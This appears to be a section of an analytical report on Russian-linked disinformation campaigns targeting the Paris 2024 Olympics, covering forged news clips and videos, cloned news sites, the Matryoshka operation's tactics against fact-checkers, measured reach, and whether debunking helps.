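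A short clip is easier to watch because it plays in the feed, without a QR code or a change of app. Part of the gap in views also comes from how X counts them. It records a view when a post appears on someone's screen, which requires much less of the viewer than watching a four-part film. But many short AI videos fail too. OpenAI studied an influence operation called Stop News, which posted 56 videos with an AI newsreader on TikTok. They averaged 105 likes, and views ranged from 87 to 63,300.

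A better argument for short clips is that they are cheap to make. The CBC fake was the most successful of at least 35 videos, so comparing it with the Cruise film means comparing the best of many attempts with a single expensive one. A forger who makes dozens of clips doesn't need most of them to succeed. Forgers can also make clips quickly enough to follow the news. The CBC fake came out during the Games and was about a team competing in them, whereas the film appeared 13 months before the Paris Games and attacked officials whom most people couldn't name.

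The platforms each fake spread on probably explain most of the remaining difference in audience size. Both started on Telegram, but the CBC clip spread to X and Facebook, where people who would never follow a pro-Kremlin channel could see it. The film was no longer on YouTube and depended on persuading people to come to Telegram. The clip's promoters also used bots on X, which makes its million views hard to trust, so the real gap between the two audiences could be much smaller than the reported one.

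## The wider campaign against the Paris Games and its effect

The Cruise film was about corrupt sports officials, but most of the forgeries that followed were about whether Paris was safe to visit. Clint Watts told RFE/RL in July 2024 that Russian operations had once targeted the IOC's integrity and were now trying to "create havoc or panic potentially in Paris".

The forgers could exploit a real fear of terrorism. In April 2024 President Emmanuel Macron confirmed that France had alternative plans for the opening ceremony in case the terrorist threat worsened (RNZ, 2024). The threat was genuine. 112.ua's *France declared three attempted attacks during the Olympics* relays an AP report in which the national anti-terrorist prosecutor said that police had prevented three attacks around the Games and arrested five people.

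### Forgeries with a firm attribution

Microsoft firmly attributes several kinds of forgery to Storm-1679 but hasn't published its evidence. The most common were fake news clips. One carried the branding of the broadcaster Euronews and claimed that Parisians were buying property insurance because they expected terrorism. Another imitated a France 24 report and claimed that ticket holders had returned 24% of Olympic tickets out of the same fear. Both clips described what other people were supposedly doing, which may be more unsettling than a warning alone.

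Storm-1679 also made fake video press releases in which the CIA and the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence agency, appeared to tell people to stay away from the Games because of the risk of an attack.

In autumn 2023, accounts linked to the group posted images of graffiti, supposedly painted in Paris, that threatened Israelis attending the Games. Several referred to the 1972 Munich Olympics, where the Palestinian group Black September killed 11 members of the Israeli team and a West German police officer. VIGINUM's *Synthèse de la menace informationnelle ayant visé les Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2024) describes one design that showed two hands passing a gun above the logos of Munich 1972 and Paris 2024. Microsoft found no independent confirmation that the graffiti existed and thought the images were probably made digitally. VIGINUM couldn't authenticate them either, and noticed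 that Doppelganger accounts were among those spreading them. One group may have made the images and another helped circulate them.

Microsoft is equally firm that Doppelganger's operators cloned the websites of *Le Parisien* and *Le Point* and filled them with articles that predicted violence and attacked Macron's government. The fake *Le Parisien* kept the newspaper's name in its web address and changed only the ending, so a reader who followed a link from social media could easily miss the difference. Doppelganger also ran 15 French-language "news" sites of its own, which alleged corruption inside the IOC, the main theme of the Cruise film.

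On X, Doppelganger accounts used the hashtag #JOPourris, or "rotten Olympics". In *Russia-linked operations target Paris 2024 Olympics*, DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank Atlantic Council, counted 65 tweets with the hashtag between 1 June and 15 July 2024. The three with the widest reach were all retweets of a fake news outlet called Le Belligerant, which said the Seine was unfit for swimming and urged people to return their tickets. The complaint about the river had some basis, as poor water quality delayed the Olympic triathlon in late July. VIGINUM found that the hashtag gained little visibility.

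### Forgeries with a suspected Russian origin

A different forged CIA video, circulated in June 2024, warned Americans not to use the Paris metro. Payne (2024), in *CIA Did NOT Issue Warning To US Citizens To Avoid Paris Metro*, found it in a 14 June post and noted that such warnings normally come from the State Department. The CIA called the video a fabrication. Microsoft's report came out 12 days before that post, so it doesn't establish who made this video. DFRLab found 30 accounts posting it with the #JOPourris hashtag, but said only that it could be linked to Storm-1679 and Doppelganger.

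The false Grey Wolves threat is a stronger case. In November 2023 a Russian-language account on X posted a video bearing the symbol of the Grey Wolves, a Turkish ultranationalist organisation. It used footage of the Munich attack to hint at a repeat in Paris. Many people believed it was real, and the Israeli Olympic Committee responded publicly. Microsoft did not say who was responsible but suspected a Russian operation, because pro-Russian bots had spread the video heavily. VIGINUM later reported that Telegram channels tied to Russia's influence apparatus had also circulated it. Neither finding shows who made the video. The best evidence of that is that the Social Design Agency included it in a folder for the Presidential Administration.

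The false Hamas video reached far more people. It began circulating widely on 23 July 2024, three days before the opening ceremony. In it, a man with a Palestinian scarf over his face threatened in Arabic that "rivers of blood" would flow through Paris, and held up a mannequin's severed head. According to NewsGuard's *2024 Paris Olympics Misinformation Tracking Center*, the head represented Marianne, the symbol of the French Republic. The threat was easy to believe because, as JTA's *Researchers debunk viral video appearing to show Hamas member* (2024) explains, concern about the Israeli team was already so great that France had promised its members round-the-clock security.

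Hamas denied making the video, and the available evidence supports the denial. NewsGuard couldn't find it on any of the group's usual channels. VIGINUM noted that the speaker's Arabic was correct but his intonation was off, so Arabic may not have been his first language. DFRLab cites the researcher Tal Hagin, who traced the first copy to a nearly inactive account that was a couple of months old.

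Microsoft said the fake Hamas video was likely the work of Storm-1516, not of the group it holds responsible for the Cruise film. CORRECTIV's journalists connect Storm-1516 with John Mark Dougan. The New Arab's *Fake Hamas Olympics threat video linked to 'Russian disinformation', says Microsoft* quotes Microsoft's reasoning that the video closely matched earlier Storm-1516 operations, including another fake Hamas video. The French security sources and experts interviewed by AFP reporter Zamora said only that the video could be Russian.

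The evidence that Storm-1516 works for the Russian state has grown since then. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) blamed Russia for the group and for 77 of its campaigns. VIGINUM linked the group to Dougan and to a possible GRU officer. By April 2026, according to The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026), VIGINUM was describing Storm-1516 as a GRU operation. If Storm-1516 made the Hamas video, this evidence makes a Russian origin more likely, but the link between the group and the video still depends on the resemblance Microsoft saw.

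### How Matryoshka reached journalists

Matryoshka's operators distributed their forgeries in an unusual way, which VIGINUM described in June 2024. Two or three accounts, which VIGINUM calls "seeders", post the same forgery on X within minutes of each other. Between 30 and 45 minutes later, two or three other accounts, the "quoters", begin sharing those posts in replies to journalists, news outlets and fact-checkers, asking them to check whether the material is genuine. The quoters continue for several hours, replying every 45 seconds on average, and each operation has 50 to 150 targets.

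In May 2024, for example, the operators circulated a forged notice from the City of Paris. It asked residents not to turn on their air conditioning, because the waves it gave off might disturb the drones protecting Olympic sites.

The operators probably did this work by hand. VIGINUM found mistakes that software would be unlikely to make, such as quoters pasting in each other's text or tagging the wrong person. The operators apparently targeted an account called "unclelobs" because they mistook it for the magazine *Le Nouvel Obs*. Many of the accounts they used seem to have come from a company that sells accounts, and a few still had its name in their profiles weeks before the operators used them.

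VIGINUM counted at least 90 operations from September 2023 onwards, targeting more than 500 accounts. Most were about Ukraine, but many were about the Games. An operation could reach very few people. On 24 April 2024 the operators began sending 162 accounts an image of fake graffiti in the style of Lekto, a French street artist. By 2 May it had 720 views.

VIGINUM concluded from low figures like these that the operators mainly wanted to discredit fact-checkers and use up their time, and that reaching an audience was secondary. That is plausible, since urging fact-checkers to examine a fake makes it harder to fool the public. But views would also be low if the operators had wanted a large audience and failed to reach one.

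Check First's *Operation Overload* supports VIGINUM's reading. Check First counted more than 800 targeted organisations, nearly 2,400 tweets, over 200 emails and more than 250 fact-checks that mentioned the forgeries, and concluded that the operation had achieved its goals. That is true if the goal was to keep fact-checkers busy, but the fact-checks would be a poor result for an attempt to persuade people, because they told readers the material was fake.

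### Warnings before the Games and results afterwards

French officials shared Watts's concern. Macron said Russia was "without a doubt" targeting the Games and was putting out stories "every day" saying France could not host them. Christophe Lemoine, a foreign ministry spokesman, said France was "under attack" and expected the campaign to speed up as the Games approached.

The IOC sounded calmer. "Clearly there is a campaign of some sort going on," its spokesman Mark Adams said in July 2024, in remarks reported by The Moscow Times. He called it "part of the divided world we live in". Earlier that year, hoaxers in Russia had also telephoned Thomas Bach, pretending to represent the African Union Commission.

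VIGINUM's review, published in September 2024, was much less alarming than the officials' warnings. It counted 43 operations against the Games between April 2023 and 8 September 2024, a total that covers every foreign actor VIGINUM detected, not only Russia. In the summer of 2023, pro-Azerbaijani accounts called for a boycott, and pro-Iranian accounts forged Amnesty International material to attack the Israeli team. In June 2024, an AI-made video in Mandarin compared the Seine to the Ganges. Six weeks later, a Telegram channel that often supplies Matryoshka posted a fake Indian news clip making the same comparison, so the subject of a forgery doesn't reliably show who made it.

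VIGINUM found that most of the 43 operations struggled to become visible enough in French-language debate to affect the running of the Games. Their content usually circulated only among the accounts that first posted it and a few early amplifiers.

These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Watts and the French officials were mostly describing what Russia was trying to do, while VIGINUM was judging how much effect it had. The prediction that activity would grow was right, since DFRLab saw the same Telegram channel post more fakes about the Games in July, but the feared panic did not happen. Microsoft had also warned of staged protests or provocations near the venues, but VIGINUM attributed none to Russia in its review.

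VIGINUM's verdict covers only debate in French, though, and the campaign's biggest successes were elsewhere. A pro-Russian propagandist known as Aussie Cossack shared the Hamas video in a post that drew more than 25 million views on X. He had a little over 60,000 followers, so most of those views must have come from X's recommendations or from bots. VIGINUM is also part of the French government, which had an interest in a successful Games. It suggests that the work of journalists, civil society and public authorities may help to explain the forgers' low reach. That may be true, but nobody knows how far the forgeries would have spread without that work.

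Microsoft's forecast about bots came true, but the bots may not have mattered much. Just before the Games, a music video mocking Paris appeared online, showing actors wading into AI-generated rats and rubbish. Daily Herald's *Russian disinformation slams Paris and amplifies Khelif claims to undermine the Olympics* reports that 30,000 bots linked to a Russian group helped it spread. DFRLab's figures suggest the bots helped little. The Doppelganger accounts identified by the security company HarfangLab got 13,000 views and more than 4,000 reposts, about one repost for every three views, which looks like bots sharing with other bots. Aussie Cossack's post of the same video got 6.6 million views.

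### The ticket claim

Official sales figures can be used to check the fake France 24 report. By May 2023, just before the Cruise film appeared, the organisers had sold 6.8 million Olympic tickets, about 70% of those on offer, according to *Already 6.8 million tickets sold for Olympic Games* (2023). Olympic sales had reached 8.7 million shortly before the opening ceremony, according to ABC News' *Record 9.7 million tickets have been sold for Paris Olympics* (2024). The final total was 9.5 million, compared with 8.2 million for London in 2012, according to Pretot's *Olympics-Paris 2024 Games break record ticket sales* (2024).

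If buyers had returned 24% of their tickets by the spring of 2024, the organisers would have had to resell at least 1.6 million tickets while also selling more than ever. The sales totals don't show how many tickets were returned, so they don't strictly disprove the claim, but they make it very hard to believe.

Ticket sales are evidence against the idea that fear was emptying the stadiums. *Paris Games chief hails 12 million tickets sold for Olympics and Paralympics* (Nouvian, 2024) reports that sales across both Games came to 95% of capacity. Roughly 800,000 of the Olympic tickets seem to have sold in the last days before the opening and during the Games, when the Hamas video was most visible. Some people may still have stayed at home. French people bought 62% of the Olympic tickets, according to *The Paris 2024 Games in numbers* (City of Paris), so the absence of some nervous foreign visitors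 would be easy to miss in the total.

VIGINUM warned against judging such campaigns only by their immediate results. It is concerned that a steady supply of divisive stories can deepen existing splits in French society, even if each story does badly, and can make it harder to tell manipulated information from honest opinion. The concern is reasonable, but VIGINUM offers no measurements to support it, and it would be difficult to disprove.

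### Does exposing forgeries help?

Watts told RFE/RL that Microsoft had published its report so that people would recognise this kind of material as possible disinformation "just designed to scare you". In his view, public awareness can weaken such campaigns. However, VIGINUM found that some public debunking of new forgeries gave them an audience they would probably not have reached on their own, and that Matryoshka's operators seemed to be exploiting this.

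Watts apparently accepts the point. Detector Media's *Disinformation campaigns through which Russia is trying to discredit the Olympics* (2024) reports that he told the *New York Times* a fake gains views and new audiences when fact-checkers with large followings examine it. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, agreed that fact-checks can spread a fake further but didn't think this helped the propagandists much. He has a good argument, because the extra viewers see the forgery labelled as fake, but nobody in this dispute has measured what those viewers end up believing.

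Much of the disagreement disappears if warnings about a campaign are treated separately from debunks of single forgeries. Microsoft's report described a pattern that readers could use to recognise the next fake. The Lekto graffiti had only 720 views, so an article about it would mostly have introduced it to people who had never seen it. The Hamas video had already spread widely, so debunking it was unlikely to add much to its reach. VIGINUM also found that forgeries gained the most visibility from French public figures with large audiences who repeated them, as happened with the Hamas video, rather than from fact-checkers.

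VIGINUM advises estimating, before publishing anything about a forgery, how likely it is to spread beyond the online communities where it started and have effects offline. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because the operators fake the signs of popularity that a fact-checker would look for. Check First found that the operators' emails described images of fake graffiti as going viral on X and linked to copies on "many websites", some of which the operators controlled.
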